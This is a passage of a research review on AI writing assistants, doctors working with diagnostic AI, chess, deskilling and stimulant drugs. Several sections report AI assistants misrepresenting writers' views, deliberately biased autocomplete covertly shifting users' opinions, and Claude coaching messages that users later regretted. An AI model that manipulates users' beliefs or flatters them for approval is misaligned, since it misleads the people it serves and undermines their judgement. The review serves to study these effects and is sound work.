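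They had more success when they generated several drafts and chose among them. For this they trained two reward models, which are models that score text, on the ratings from the main study. One predicts where readers would place the writer of a given draft on a scale from 0 (strongly against) to 100 (strongly in favour). The other predicts, from her list of reasons, where readers would have placed the paragraph she would have written herself. The system then compares how far each is from the midpoint:

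δ = |draft − 50| − |own text − 50|

δ is positive if the draft would make her look more extreme than her own words would, and negative if it would make her look more moderate. The system multiplies the size of the error by 0.688 if δ is positive and by 0.448 if δ is negative, then picks the draft with the lowest result. The weights come from the shares of writers who objected to each kind of error.

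Suppose a tenant's own paragraph in favour of rent control would come out at 70. A draft at 78 is 8 points too extreme and scores about 5.5. A draft at 60 is 10 points too moderate and scores about 4.5. The system picks the lower score, so it chooses the draft at 60 even though it is further from her position.

This method cut the polarising effect by 54.6 per cent, to 3.4 points. Writers also preferred the AI text less often, in 48.8 per cent of cases, down from 58.9 per cent. Readers who find a writer extreme also tend to find her confident, clear and knowledgeable, so the milder drafts lost some of the qualities that writers wanted. Röttger and colleagues conclude that developers have little incentive to build less distorting assistants. The incentive is weak, but writers still preferred the more faithful drafts to their own work almost half the time, so a company could offer them without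 losing most of the appeal.

### Suggestions that change the writer's mind

The writers in these studies had written down their views before a model got involved. Autocomplete acts earlier, offering to finish a sentence while a person is still typing. Waldron (2023), in *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions*, described an experiment in which Maurice Jakesch asked more than 1,500 people whether social media is good for society. People with a biased assistant were twice as likely as those without AI to write a paragraph agreeing with the assistant. They were also more likely to say afterwards that they held that opinion.

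Sterling Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues followed this up with two experiments on 2,582 people, published in *Science Advances* in March 2026 as *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues*. In the first experiment, according to Dolan's *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (2026), 1,485 people wrote about standardised tests in education. One group wrote without help. Another saw AI suggestions of about 24 words, which the researchers had set up to favour testing, and could insert them with the tab key. A third group read the AI's arguments as a list before writing.

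Afterwards, people who had written with the biased autocomplete were nearly half a point closer to its position on a five-point scale than people who had written alone, a difference of about an eighth of the scale's range. The list of arguments had a weaker effect, so the information in the suggestions cannot explain the whole shift.

Attitudes also shifted among the roughly 30 per cent of users who accepted no suggestions. These users selected themselves, so they may differ from the others in ways that random assignment doesn't balance. But they turned down every argument for testing, so they probably included many of its opponents, which should have made a shift towards testing harder to find.

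In the second experiment, the researchers recorded the opinions of 1,097 people weeks before each wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking. The views of those who used the assistant moved towards its side, while the control group's views did not change. Warning some participants about the bias beforehand did not reduce the shift, nor did telling others about it immediately afterwards. Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn’t just change how you write* quotes Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, as saying "Nothing helped". Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* reports that about three quarters of the people who had AI support called its suggestions "reasonable and balanced".

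These experiments used deliberately biased assistants, so they show what such a tool can do, not what the one in an ordinary email program does. They also measured only short-term effects. Williams-Ceci told Dolan that people might adjust their stated opinion to match what they have just written, infer their opinion from having written it, or have one side's arguments fresher in their minds. If the arguments are merely fresher, the effect could fade within days.

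Naaman remarks that 20,000 people in Pennsylvania would be enough to flip an election. No one has shown that a half-point shift on a survey changes how people vote. Still, a company or government that could set the bias of a widely used assistant could influence its users without most of them noticing, and warnings like those in this experiment would not remove that influence.

### Judging ideas instead of producing them

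In *Reactive Writers* (2026), Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues had 19 people write with an opinionated autocomplete. They interviewed each person straight afterwards, replaying the session and pausing it to ask what the person had been thinking.

People writing alone usually begin by searching their memories for something to say. In these sessions, a suggestion appeared whenever the writer paused for about two seconds, which is often when people are working out their next thought. One participant said, "Well, now I'm not thinking about what I'm writing. I'm reading the sentence." Writers then asked themselves whether they agreed with the suggestion, and many kept it as long as they didn't disagree. They then added examples from their own lives, so a point that came from the AI ended up in the writer's own voice. Bhat and colleagues call this "reactive writing."

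One participant had planned to write mostly about the benefits of social media but accepted suggestions about fake news, mental health and harassment because they "weren't wrong". Another read the first few suggestions in full, came to trust them, and then began pressing tab before reading to the end. Most participants still felt in control because they could reject or rewrite anything, but they did not choose which ideas the assistant suggested. Even those who disagreed sometimes spent their paragraph arguing against a point they would not otherwise have raised.

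The team also analysed 1,291 writing sessions from Jakesch's earlier experiment. People with AI took about 31 per cent of their text from it but finished only about 7.5 per cent sooner, because reading suggestions used up much of the time they saved. If a writer saw at least one suggestion on a topic, the odds that her essay covered it were about four times as high, and the odds that she wrote about it in her own words were 1.65 times as high.

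Those ratios probably exaggerate the assistant's influence, because the software based its suggestions on what the person had just typed. Someone already writing about addiction would see more suggestions about it. Comparing whole groups avoids this problem, because people were randomly assigned a positive or a critical assistant. People with the positive assistant wrote more about global connections and friendship, while those with the critical one wrote more about addiction, bullying and loneliness. Both groups also covered a narrower range of topics than people who wrote without an assistant.

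Bhat and colleagues recommend that software show inline suggestions only when the writer's direction is clear, and put new ideas somewhere less intrusive, such as a sidebar. Naaman told Science News that he turns to AI only after writing down his own thoughts, so that he knows the idea started with him. This should help protect his ideas, but it would not ensure that readers see him accurately. The writers in Röttger's experiment also wrote down their own thoughts first, and the AI versions still misrepresented them.

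### Messages to partners and relatives

Unlike political paragraphs, personal messages usually go to someone the writer knows, and a mistake can end the relationship. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for signs that people hand such matters over to AI. They analysed 1.5 million conversations with the assistant Claude from about a week in December 2025. Sharma and McCain worked at the time for Anthropic, which makes Claude.

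To protect users' privacy, language models read the conversations and graded them from "none" to "severe" on each scale. One scale measured how much users left value judgements to the AI, for instance by asking whether they were a good person. Another measured how much they handed over actions that depend on their values, such as deciding what to say to a partner. The models graded 7,883 conversations as moderate or severe for judgement and 13,172 for action. If these counts cover the whole sample, that is about one conversation in 190 for judgement and one in 114 for action. Between one in 1,000 and one in 10,000 conversations were severe on each scale.

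About 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle showed a moderate or severe risk of distorting the user's beliefs, judgements or actions, compared with under 1 per cent of those about software. In one common pattern, users asked Claude what to write to someone they were courting. Claude gave them the exact words and emojis, and sometimes told them how many hours to wait before sending the message. The users then came back for the next instruction.

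Sharma and colleagues could not measure how often people sent such messages, because many users never mention what they did next. In about one in 5,600 conversations, they found signs that a user had done something inconsistent with their own values. In one cluster of around 50 cases, Claude had drafted or coached messages that users then sent to romantic interests, former partners or relatives. Many immediately regretted sending them and made remarks such as "it wasn't me" and "I should have listened to my own intuition".

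These people approved the messages before sending them, so their regret is evidence against the idea that approving a text makes it one's own. This evidence is not decisive, because people whose messages were badly received have a motive to blame the tool, and people whose messages went well would have less reason to come back and discuss who really wrote them.

The counts are rough. In a check against human graders, more than 95 per cent of the model's grades fell within one level of the human's, but the cutoff for counting a conversation falls between "mild" and "moderate", which are only one level apart. An initial filter also missed about a tenth of the relevant conversations. The study covers one company's product and looks at each conversation separately, so a woman who planned a divorce with Claude over three months would appear as a series of unrelated chats. Sharma and colleagues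 think their figures for actual harm are probably a lower bound.

In a separate sample of conversations that users had rated, those with a moderate or severe risk got a thumbs up more often than average. Conversations in which users had already acted against their values, often with regret, got ratings well below average. Someone can therefore like a draft at first and later regret sending it. Developers who train assistants on immediate reactions will learn mainly from that first impression.

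A smaller group of users seemed unable to manage without the assistant. The researchers found moderate or severe dependence in 3,850 conversations, including some in which people asked whether to shower or eat first. It is impossible to tell from a sample of single conversations whether these people lost an ability or never had it.

### Better letters that sound alike

Many people who use an assistant would otherwise send a worse letter, or none. If a tenant uses one to correct a letter about her boiler written in her second language, she may get a response from a landlord who would have ignored her own version. He loses no useful information when software corrects her grammar, because her mistakes have nothing to do with the boiler.

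Röttger and colleagues' results suggest that weaker writers gain the most. Writers whose own paragraphs ranked near the bottom for apparent confidence rose by 18.3 points with AI, while those near the top rose by 2.6. Some of that difference may be a statistical artefact, because a paragraph that a few readers happened to underrate will tend to look better in any second comparison. But the same pattern held on every scale the researchers tested for it, including clarity and knowledge.

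This help is also part of why texts become more alike. If an assistant makes hesitant writers sound much more confident and barely changes confident ones, everyone ends up sounding fairly confident. Readers' ratings were more similar for AI-assisted paragraphs than for human ones on 22 of the 29 measures. Claude, DeepSeek and ChatGPT all shifted impressions in the same direction on nearly every measure, so using different assistants would restore little of the variety.

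When AI evens out tone and fluency, readers lose a way to tell a firm believer from someone thinking aloud, or a knowledgeable applicant from one who is bluffing. Röttger and colleagues note that some employers may already distrust written applications and rely on other evidence. If they do, good writers lose an advantage they had earned, and weak writers gain less than the ratings suggest.

Sometimes a group needs a common text, though. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues at Google DeepMind, *Science*, 2024) describes a system called the Habermas Machine, after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. Members of a small group each wrote an opinion on a political question. A language model drafted several statements for the whole group, and a second model predicted how each member would rank them. The system put forward the statement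 with the broadest predicted support, the members criticised it, and the language model revised it.

Across experiments with 5,734 people, participants preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators about 56 per cent of the time, and groups were often less divided afterwards. The human mediators were not trained professionals, so this is a modest result. The later findings on writing assistance show that readers find AI text clearer and more informative and are more easily persuaded by it, so some participants may have moved towards a statement because it was well written rather than because it captured what they shared.

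The Habermas Machine nevertheless has safeguards that autocomplete lacks. People write their opinions before the model writes anything, they know that the draft is a proposal, and the procedure requires them to criticise it. Group members also disagree, so each has a reason to look for places where the draft favours someone else.

### Does approval make a text one's own?

People have long adopted as their own words they did not write. A president delivers a speechwriter's lines, and a customer signs a contract she could never have drafted. They are responsible for those words because they approved them. If a tenant sends a letter threatening to withhold rent, her landlord may hold her to it even if software chose the wording. This is a sound defense of AI assistance, and a rule that let people disown whatever a machine had drafted would be much worse.

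When people call an opinion someone's own, they take it as evidence of what she thinks, as well as holding her responsible for it. Her approval of text an assistant helped write is weaker evidence of her views than it looks. Jakesch's experiment randomly gave people an assistant that praised social media or one that attacked it. The two groups produced systematically different essays, and people interviewed about the same task mostly felt they had stayed in control. If someone would have approved either essay, her approval of one is little evidence of which view she held before writing.

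No one forms opinions alone. A friend's remark or the morning's newspaper might have led the same woman to a different opinion, and nobody says that her views therefore belong to the friend. But friends and newspapers disagree with one another, and a person usually knows which of them she has been listening to. By contrast, a few assistants serve hundreds of millions of people, and most participants in the experiments by Williams-Ceci and colleagues denied that the assistant had influenced them.

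Approval means more when the person has something to compare the text with. T15 could compare the words on his screen with the sentence he had tried to say. The tenant can check her letter about the boiler against what happened and strike out a leak that never occurred. If she asks for a paragraph on rent control, she can check its facts in the same way, but she can compare its opinion only with her own, which may have begun to change when she read the draft.

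## Doctors who work with diagnostic AI

A biopsy or the later course of an illness often shows whether a diagnosis was right, while no test can settle whether a paragraph about rent control states the tenant's real opinion. Researchers who study diagnosis can therefore count how often doctors are right alone, how often an AI is right alone, and how often doctors are right after seeing the AI's answer. They can also take the AI away and see how well the doctors manage without it.

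Usually the doctor makes the decision, using advice from the program, which fits the definition of augmentation. The safety of this arrangement depends on whether the doctor can recognise the program's mistakes.

### When a second judgement lowers accuracy

An early trial of GPT-4 had a discouraging result. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports that 50 doctors took part and had an hour to work through up to six written cases.

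A trial randomly assigned doctors to use the usual reference works with or without GPT-4. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reports that doctors scored 76 per cent with GPT-4 and 74 per cent without it. Access to GPT-4 therefore made little difference to their scores, even though GPT-4 scored 92 per cent when working alone.

Simple arithmetic shows how this can happen. Suppose an AI answers a yes-or-no question, such as whether a mole is malignant, correctly for 90 patients in 100. A doctor reviews every answer and overrules ten of them. Since there are only two possible answers, one of the two must be right each time they disagree. If the doctor is right in four of the ten cases, she corrects four errors and spoils six good answers, so the pair gets 88 right. If she is right in six, she corrects six and spoils four, and the pair gets 92. In general:

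accuracy of the pair = A + r(2q − 1)

Here A is the AI's accuracy, r is the share of all cases in which the doctor overrules it, and q is the share of those cases in which she is right. Her review helps only if q is above one half.

A doctor who would diagnose only 70 of 100 patients correctly on her own can still improve on an AI that gets 90 right, if she overrules it mostly when it is wrong. But the AI's errors are hard to find. If she overruled ten of its answers at random, she would on average correct one error and make nine right answers wrong, leaving 82 patients correctly diagnosed. To break even, she would need five of those ten answers to be errors, five times as many as she would find by chance.

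The doctor's task gets harder as the AI improves. If the AI is right in 99 of 100 cases and she still overrules ten of its answers, she corrects at most one error and replaces at least nine right answers with wrong ones, so the pair gets at most 91 right. To do better, she would have to overrule the AI much less often, as would an engineer reviewing AI-written code.

The formula gives all errors equal weight, but doctors don't, because missing a melanoma is worse than removing a harmless mole. A doctor who overrules the AI only when ordering extra biopsies might lower the pair's accuracy but still save lives.

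### What the earlier experiments found

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023, in medicine and other fields. They measured differences in standard deviations so that they could compare tests with different scoring. On average, people working with AI did 0.64 better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than either the person or the AI alone, whichever was better.

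The result depended heavily on whether people or the AI performed better alone. When people were better, the combination outperformed both by 0.46. When the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone by 0.54. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with two tasks from one set of experiments. The AI was right 73 per cent of the time on each. People spotted fake hotel reviews with 55 per cent accuracy alone and 69 per cent with the AI, so they would have done better to copy its answers. They identified birds with 81 per cent accuracy alone and 90 per cent with the AI.

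Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust AI. This hypothesis is plausible because knowing about birds should help someone notice when AI misidentifies one. If it is right, people lose the ability to improve on AI at about the point where AI becomes better than them at the task.

Combinations of people and AI did better at creating things such as text or images, though the gain was too uncertain to distinguish from zero. Showing people the AI's confidence or an explanation of its answer made no reliable difference.

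Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined the same 74 papers and found that most had given people little chance to learn. The typical experiment had 30 trials, no practice and no feedback on whether an answer was right. Only ten papers included feedback. When people got explanations without feedback, the human–AI combination performed worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.31. When they got both, it performed better by 0.3, although the uncertainty range includes zero.

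None of the experiments randomly varied the feedback, so other differences between them could explain the pattern. Feedback is also scarce in some branches of medicine. A radiologist who reads a scan as clear may never hear that another hospital found a tumour two years later.

### Trials with newer systems

In *From Tool to Teammate*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025) tried to improve on the GPT-4 trial by changing how doctors and the model worked together. They instructed a version of GPT-4 to make its own assessment of a case and set out where it agreed and disagreed with the doctor's. Of 70 US doctors, 27 saw the AI's opinion first and 43 wrote down their own before consulting it.

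Doctors who saw the AI's opinion first scored 85 per cent. Those who answered first scored 75 per cent on their own and 82 after seeing the AI's answer. Everett and colleagues give the AI's score as 90 per cent in their abstract and 87 in their results. Neither group's score differed significantly from the AI's, but the researchers scored only 30 of the AI's answers, too few to rule out a gap of several points. They also found signs that the AI's answer leaned towards the doctor's when it received that along with the case, despite instructions to assess the case independently. This would make the AI less useful as a check on the doctor.

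The gap between doctors using AI and AI working alone persisted with a stronger model. For *First, do NOHARM*, a preprint since expanded to cover newer systems, Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) had 101 US generalist doctors write treatment plans for cases based on real requests for specialist advice. Each doctor handled two cases with conventional resources, two with GPT-5.4 and two with any tool they liked. Access to AI raised their scores, but they still scored below many AI systems working alone. Those who used AI exchanged an average of only 1.8 messages with it per case and often left its good suggestions out of their plans.

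Wu and colleagues calculate that if the doctors had added everything GPT-5.4 recommended to their own plans, the combined plans would have scored higher than either the doctors' or the model's alone, so the doctors' plans included useful things that the model's lacked. But the marking program counted an action as missing unless a plan stated it, and a busy doctor may not write down that she would tell a patient to come back if the fever persists. Part of the AI's lead could therefore come from writing fuller answers.

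The AI systems also made errors that could have caused severe harm, in between 2.9 and 24.6 per cent of cases depending on the system. The figure would have been 37 per cent if the doctor had done nothing. More than 80 per cent of the severe errors were omissions. A doctor reading a plan may question a wrong drug, but she has to think of a missing test herself.

In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) asked 46 dermatology doctors 16 multiple-choice questions each. The doctors answered alone, then saw the answer of an AI called CORA, with citations to textbooks, guidelines and case reports, and could change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 per cent. They corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right ones to wrong ones.

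By the published counts, CORA was right in 644 of the 736 decisions, or 87.5 per cent, so the doctors would have scored higher by always copying it. In 219 decisions, either the doctor or CORA was right at the start, but not both. The doctors' final answer went against CORA in 92 of those and was right in 31, about a third, well below the half they needed to match its score.

The citations made both good and bad advice more persuasive. When CORA was wrong and the doctor had been right, doctors kept their own answer in 23 of 25 cases where they thought no citation supported CORA's, but in only 8 of 23 where they thought at least one did. These numbers are small, and the study didn't assign citations at random, so the convincing ones may have appeared with harder questions. The study also had no group that took a second look without AI, and a second look alone might have raised accuracy a little.

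Doctors can also trust AI too little. The *Third annual transplant AI symposium* reports a randomised study of 227 radiologists by Pranav Rajpurkar's team at Harvard, in which an AI model read chest X-rays better than most participants. AI assistance produced no average gain because the radiologists gave the model's answers too little weight.

*AI Consilium* (2026), which reviews several of these trials, concludes that giving doctors a strong model does not guarantee that they will perform better. The later studies improve on the 2024 result, with doctors who use AI scoring several points higher than those who don't. But none shows doctors with AI reliably beating the best AI alone, which matches what Vaccaro and colleagues found for tasks where AI outperforms people.

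However, "AI alone" is a misleading description of these tests. Before the AI saw any of the cases, someone had questioned the patients, examined them and decided which findings to record, so the trials measure whether a doctor adds anything after that work is done. An AI that scores 90 per cent on a well-prepared case might do much worse with a frightened patient who leaves out the important symptom.

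### Dividing the work in breast screening

The largest trial of AI-assisted diagnosis, MASAI, used AI risk scores to set how many radiologists read each mammogram, rather than relying on doctors to overrule the AI. It randomly assigned about 106,000 women either to Sweden's normal system, in which two radiologists read every screening mammogram, or to one in which AI scored each mammogram's risk from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10, according to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*. The AI also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists.

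Sánchez reports that radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without it, while their reading workload fell by 44 per cent. Some of the extra cancers might have been harmless, so the researchers also counted interval cancers, which are found between screening rounds after a clear result. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. This is the 12 per cent reduction in AusDoc's headline, but the uncertainty ranges from a 35 per cent reduction to an 18 per cent increase. The trial shows that AI screening was not meaningfully worse on this measure, but it did not measure deaths from breast cancer.

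This is the best evidence that patients can benefit when doctors work with AI. But the trial compared the system only with ordinary double reading, so it cannot show whether the remaining radiologist improved on what the AI would have done alone. The AI augmented one radiologist and, for most women, replaced the second reader.

Rajpurkar proposes going further by having AI read the cases it is confident about and doctors read the rest. Doctors would see the AI's opinion only when they were unsure themselves. This would keep doctors from needlessly overruling the AI in many cases, but no doctor would check the AI's confident mistakes.

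### Chess teams

Chess has a longer record of people working with machines that were overtaking them. In 1998, a year after losing to IBM's computer Deep Blue, the world champion Garry Kasparov played a match against Veselin Topalov in León, Spain, in which both players could consult a chess program during the games. The match ended 3–3, though Kasparov had beaten Topalov 4–0 without computers a month earlier. In his essay *The Chess Master and the Computer* (2010), Kasparov explained that the machines had cancelled out his advantage in calculating tactics.

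In 2005 the website Playchess held a "freestyle" tournament, open to any combination of people and computers. People using ordinary computers did better than Hydra, a computer built for chess. The winners were two American amateurs, Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, who ran three computers and beat teams that included grandmasters. Kasparov credited their win to their skill in directing the programs, and argued that weak players with a good method could beat both a strong computer and strong players with a poor method.

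This result became a popular argument for augmentation, but chess programs kept improving. A leading program on a home computer now plays far better than any human, so a person who overrules its move is usually making a mistake. In correspondence chess, where players have days for each move and may use programs, people still choose openings, compare programs and decide which lines the programs should analyse for longer. Nearly all games between leading correspondence players end in a draw.

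Those draws make it hard to tell how much people still contribute. Chess is probably a draw with perfect play, so even a good human idea may not change the result. Still, the advantage that people gave their computers in 2005 lasted years rather than generations, which leaves little time for anyone who hopes to keep people in control by augmenting them. Doctors may keep their advantage longer than chess players did, because a chess program can see the whole board, while a diagnostic program may lack information that a doctor can get by asking another question or noticing that the patient is limping.

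### What doctors can do once the AI is gone

A colonoscopy lets a doctor inspect the bowel with a camera and remove adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI can draw a box on the screen around anything that looks like an adenoma. Sánchez reviews a randomised trial of 685 patients in which doctors found at least one adenoma in 54.8 per cent of examinations with AI, compared with 40.4 per cent without it.

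*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń and colleagues, 2025) examines how experienced doctors performed without AI after it had been introduced at their centres. Four Polish centres introduced AI at the end of 2021 and afterwards used it for some colonoscopies but not others. The study compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. The adenoma detection rate fell from 28.4 per cent of 795 examinations to 22.4 per cent of 648. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the fall is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

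If AI caused this, doctors who had become used to the boxes found adenomas in about a fifth fewer patients when the boxes were missing. One possible reason is that doctors search the screen less. In an earlier experiment, Troya and colleagues found that doctors' eyes travelled a shorter distance when AI marked growths for them.

But a before-and-after comparison cannot separate the effect of AI from anything else that changed at the same time. The centres did 1,382 examinations in the later period, including those with AI, up from 795 in the earlier one, so the doctors may have been more hurried or tired. The patients may also have differed in ways that adjusting for age and sex did not capture. The later examinations done with AI found adenomas in only 25.3 per cent of patients, fewer than the same centres had found without AI a few months before. Since AI usually raises detection, this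 suggests that the later patients had fewer adenomas or that working conditions had got worse. Sánchez treats the result as a signal that needs further testing.

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, looked for the same effect in Norway. Thirteen doctors did a total of 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it, and after it was removed. The researchers counted the examinations that found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more, a measure that does not need a laboratory to identify the growth.

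| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

AI helped the less experienced doctors while they had it. After adjusting for differences between patients, Pedersen and colleagues found no reliable change in either group between the first phase and the last. For the experienced doctors, the results are consistent with anything from a fall of about five points to a rise of about two. A large, lasting loss is therefore unlikely, but the study could have missed a smaller one.

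The Norwegian study does not refute the Polish result. The Polish doctors were still using AI for other patients when the researchers measured their unaided work, while the Norwegians had stopped using it altogether. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that deskilling might fade once doctors stop using AI. The experienced Norwegians also gained nothing from AI, so they may never have relied on it enough to lose skill. A three-year study by Okumura and colleagues, which Pedersen and colleagues discuss, found no decline in unaided detection after a hospital introduced AI, although the doctors' growing experience over those years could have hidden a decline.

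### Learning with the answers at hand

A trainee is still learning her skills, so an aid that does her work might keep her from ever acquiring them. In *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning*, Hamsa Bastani and colleagues (2025) tested this with nearly a thousand Turkish high-school students studying mathematics. The students reviewed a topic with their teacher, did practice problems, and then took an exam without books or AI. During practice, some classes had only their books and notes, others had a standard chat version of GPT-4, and a third group had a tutor built on the same model. Teachers had supplied the tutor with correct solutions and common mistakes, and it was designed to give hints without revealing the answer.

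Students with the standard version scored 48 per cent higher on the practice problems than those with books, and those with the tutor scored 127 per cent higher. In the exam, students who had used the standard version scored 17 per cent lower than those who had never had AI. The students who had used the standard version had often asked it for the answer, and they did not realise that they had learned less. The students who had used the tutor did about as well as those with books.

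The tutor's design prevented the harm, but students made very large gains in practice and were still no better at mathematics on their own. The experiment cannot show how much of the protection came from the hints and how much from the correct solutions, since the standard version often made mistakes. It also used a 2023 model and measured learning over only a few lessons.

Medical training may not follow the same pattern. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) compared six Polish doctors who had learned colonoscopy with or without AI, and report that those trained with it later did better on measures of quality. Six doctors are too few to settle the matter. Still, the AI only marks a spot with a box on the screen instead of giving a finished solution, so the trainee must look at the spot and decide what it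 is, and she may learn what to look for.

### Predicted skill loss in other jobs

La Malfa, Meegahapola and colleagues (August 2026) examined a much wider range of work in *Unaccountable Delegation, Fading Skills*. They gave a language model descriptions of 2,078 job tasks and had it generate scenarios of what could go wrong if AI agents assisted with the tasks or took them over. Of the 8,356 scenarios, 1,782 involved "capability erosion", the loss of workers' skills or of their ability to oversee the AI. The model attributed 97 per cent of these to augmentation and 3 per cent to automation.

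A model wrote these scenarios, and they do not count observed harm. The 45 workers who checked a sample found it plausible, but a plausible scenario may still be rare. The 97 per cent also follows largely from the definitions. La Malfa and colleagues define automation as complete replacement of the person at the task, so no worker is left whose skill could fade. In the same way, the model attributed 99 per cent of its scenarios about lost jobs to automation.

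The content of the scenarios is more informative than that percentage. In 1,420 of the 1,782, the worker stops questioning or checking what the AI produces. She is then delegating her work to the AI rather than using it to augment her own thinking, even if her employer still calls the AI an assistant.

### Practice without the aid

The obvious remedy is for doctors to do some of their work without AI. In 2013 the US Federal Aviation Administration similarly encouraged airlines to have pilots fly by hand when conditions allowed. Chess players keep their skills partly because tournaments ban computer help during games, so even those who rely on a program at home have to play without it there.

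The Polish study is a reason to doubt that occasional practice is enough. After the centres introduced AI, their doctors still did 47 per cent of their colonoscopies without it, and detection fell in those examinations. If AI was responsible, alternating between aided and unaided examinations did not prevent the decline. Longer periods without AI, or practice in which doctors find out what they missed, might work better, but the colonoscopy studies tested neither.

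Unaided practice also carries a risk for patients. If AI helps a doctor find adenomas, the doctor is more likely to miss one when practicing without it. Practicing on recorded examinations with known results would avoid this risk and give doctors the feedback that most of the experiments lacked, but it would not give them practice steering the camera.

Another option is to have doctors commit to a diagnosis before they see the AI's. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, this took about a minute longer per case and did not significantly lower overall scores. But doctors who saw the AI's opinion first scored 8.9 points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps, so writing down their own view first may help doctors maintain their diagnostic skills but lead to somewhat worse decisions for the current patient.

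Hospitals cannot tell whether any of this works if they measure doctors' performance only with the AI. Sánchez recommends measuring it both with and without. Unaided performance matters even if the AI is always available, because doctors use the same knowledge to decide when to overrule it. In the mole example, if the doctor went from being right in 60 per cent of overrulings to 40 per cent, the doctor and AI together would go from doing better than the AI alone to doing worse.

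## Drugs taken to think better

A stimulant drug changes the state of the brain a doctor thinks with, whereas diagnostic AI gives her an answer that she can accept or reject. Healthy people who want to think better mostly take one of three prescription drugs: methylphenidate (sold as Ritalin), dextroamphetamine (a form of amphetamine) or modafinil. Doctors prescribe the first two mainly for attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD), and modafinil for narcolepsy, which makes people fall asleep during the day. Nobody has a good count of the healthy users. *How effective are pharmaceuticals for cognitive enhancement in healthy adults?* (Roberts, Jones and colleagues, 2020) cites surveys in which 5 to 55 per cent of people had tried such drugs, depending partly on which drugs the survey counted.

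### What the drugs do in the brain

Neurons signal by releasing chemicals into the narrow gaps between them, and proteins called transporters then pump the chemicals back. These chemicals include dopamine, which is mainly involved in reward and motivation, and noradrenaline, which is mainly involved in wakefulness. Methylphenidate blocks the transporters for dopamine and, more weakly, noradrenaline, so both stay active for longer. Dextroamphetamine does the same and also makes neurons release more dopamine. Modafinil blocks the dopamine transporter only weakly and affects several other chemicals, and researchers understand it less well than the other two drugs.

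*Stimulant medications affect arousal and reward, not attention networks* (Kay, Wheelock and colleagues, 2025) compared brain scans of 5,795 American children aged 8 to 11, 337 of whom had taken a stimulant that morning. The scans measured how closely activity in different brain regions rose and fell together while the child rested. Children on stimulants differed from the others mainly in regions that reflect wakefulness and in networks linked to expected reward. The attention networks showed no significant difference, although many people assume that stimulants sharpen attention directly. The overall pattern resembled that of children who slept longer, and five healthy adults showed the same main changes when they took methylphenidate.

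Kay and colleagues suggest that stimulants wake people up and make dull tasks seem more worth doing, which looks like better attention to an observer. However, *Methamphetamine modulates functional connectivity signatures of sustained attention and arousal* reports that a related drug changed a network linked to sustained attention, although that network overlaps with one linked to arousal.

If stimulants work mainly through wakefulness and motivation, they should help people most when they are tired or unmotivated. In the children's data, those who slept too little but took a stimulant got school grades as good as those of well-rested children who took none. Children with ADHD also did better on tests if they had taken a stimulant. Rested children without ADHD reacted faster on stimulants but did no better otherwise. However, the researchers didn't choose who took the drugs, and they defined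 ADHD strictly. Only 18 per cent of the children on stimulants met that definition, while 75 per cent met a looser one, so many children counted as not having ADHD probably had some trouble with attention.

A second reason why healthy people may gain little is that too much dopamine can impair thinking. *Focus on Cognitive Enhancement*, a review of these drugs, explains that too little can do the same. Performance therefore follows an inverted U as dopamine rises. Suppose, for illustration, that a person's score is 100 − (d − 10)², where d is her dopamine level, and that a pill adds 3 to d. The pill raises the score of someone who starts at 6 from 84 to 99, but lowers the score of someone who starts at 9 from 99 to 96.

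### The size of the gains

Roberts and colleagues pooled 47 studies that compared a single dose with a placebo in healthy adults who had slept normally. They measured effects in standard deviations and counted those around 0.2 as small.

| Drug | Studies | Overall effect | Abilities that reliably improved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Methylphenidate | 24 | 0.21 | Recall (0.43), sustained attention (0.42), inhibitory control (0.27) |
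| Modafinil | 14 | 0.12 | Updating of working memory (0.28) |
| Dextroamphetamine | 10 | 0.21, but could be zero | None |

If scores follow a bell curve, an effect of 0.21 would move an average person from the 50th percentile to about the 58th. Modafinil would move her to about the 55th. On recall alone, methylphenidate would move her to about the 67th, which might matter to a student before an exam if the effect carries over from the laboratory.

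Roberts and colleagues conclude that dextroamphetamine produces no improvement, but their data don't support a conclusion that strong. The drug's estimated effect was the same as methylphenidate's, and results varied so much between studies that the true effect could be anything from slight harm to an improvement of nearly half a standard deviation. However, all of the estimates may be too high, because 22 published papers lacked usable data and many of those had found no effect.

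*Prescription Stimulants' Effects on Healthy Inhibitory Control, Working Memory, and Episodic Memory* (2015), which pooled 48 studies of 1,409 people, also found small gains. *Cognitive enhancement effects of stimulants*, a randomised trial of methylphenidate, modafinil and caffeine, found a few small improvements. *Pills or Push-Ups?*, a review of alternatives to such drugs, concludes that the drugs are no more effective than sleep, exercise or computer training.

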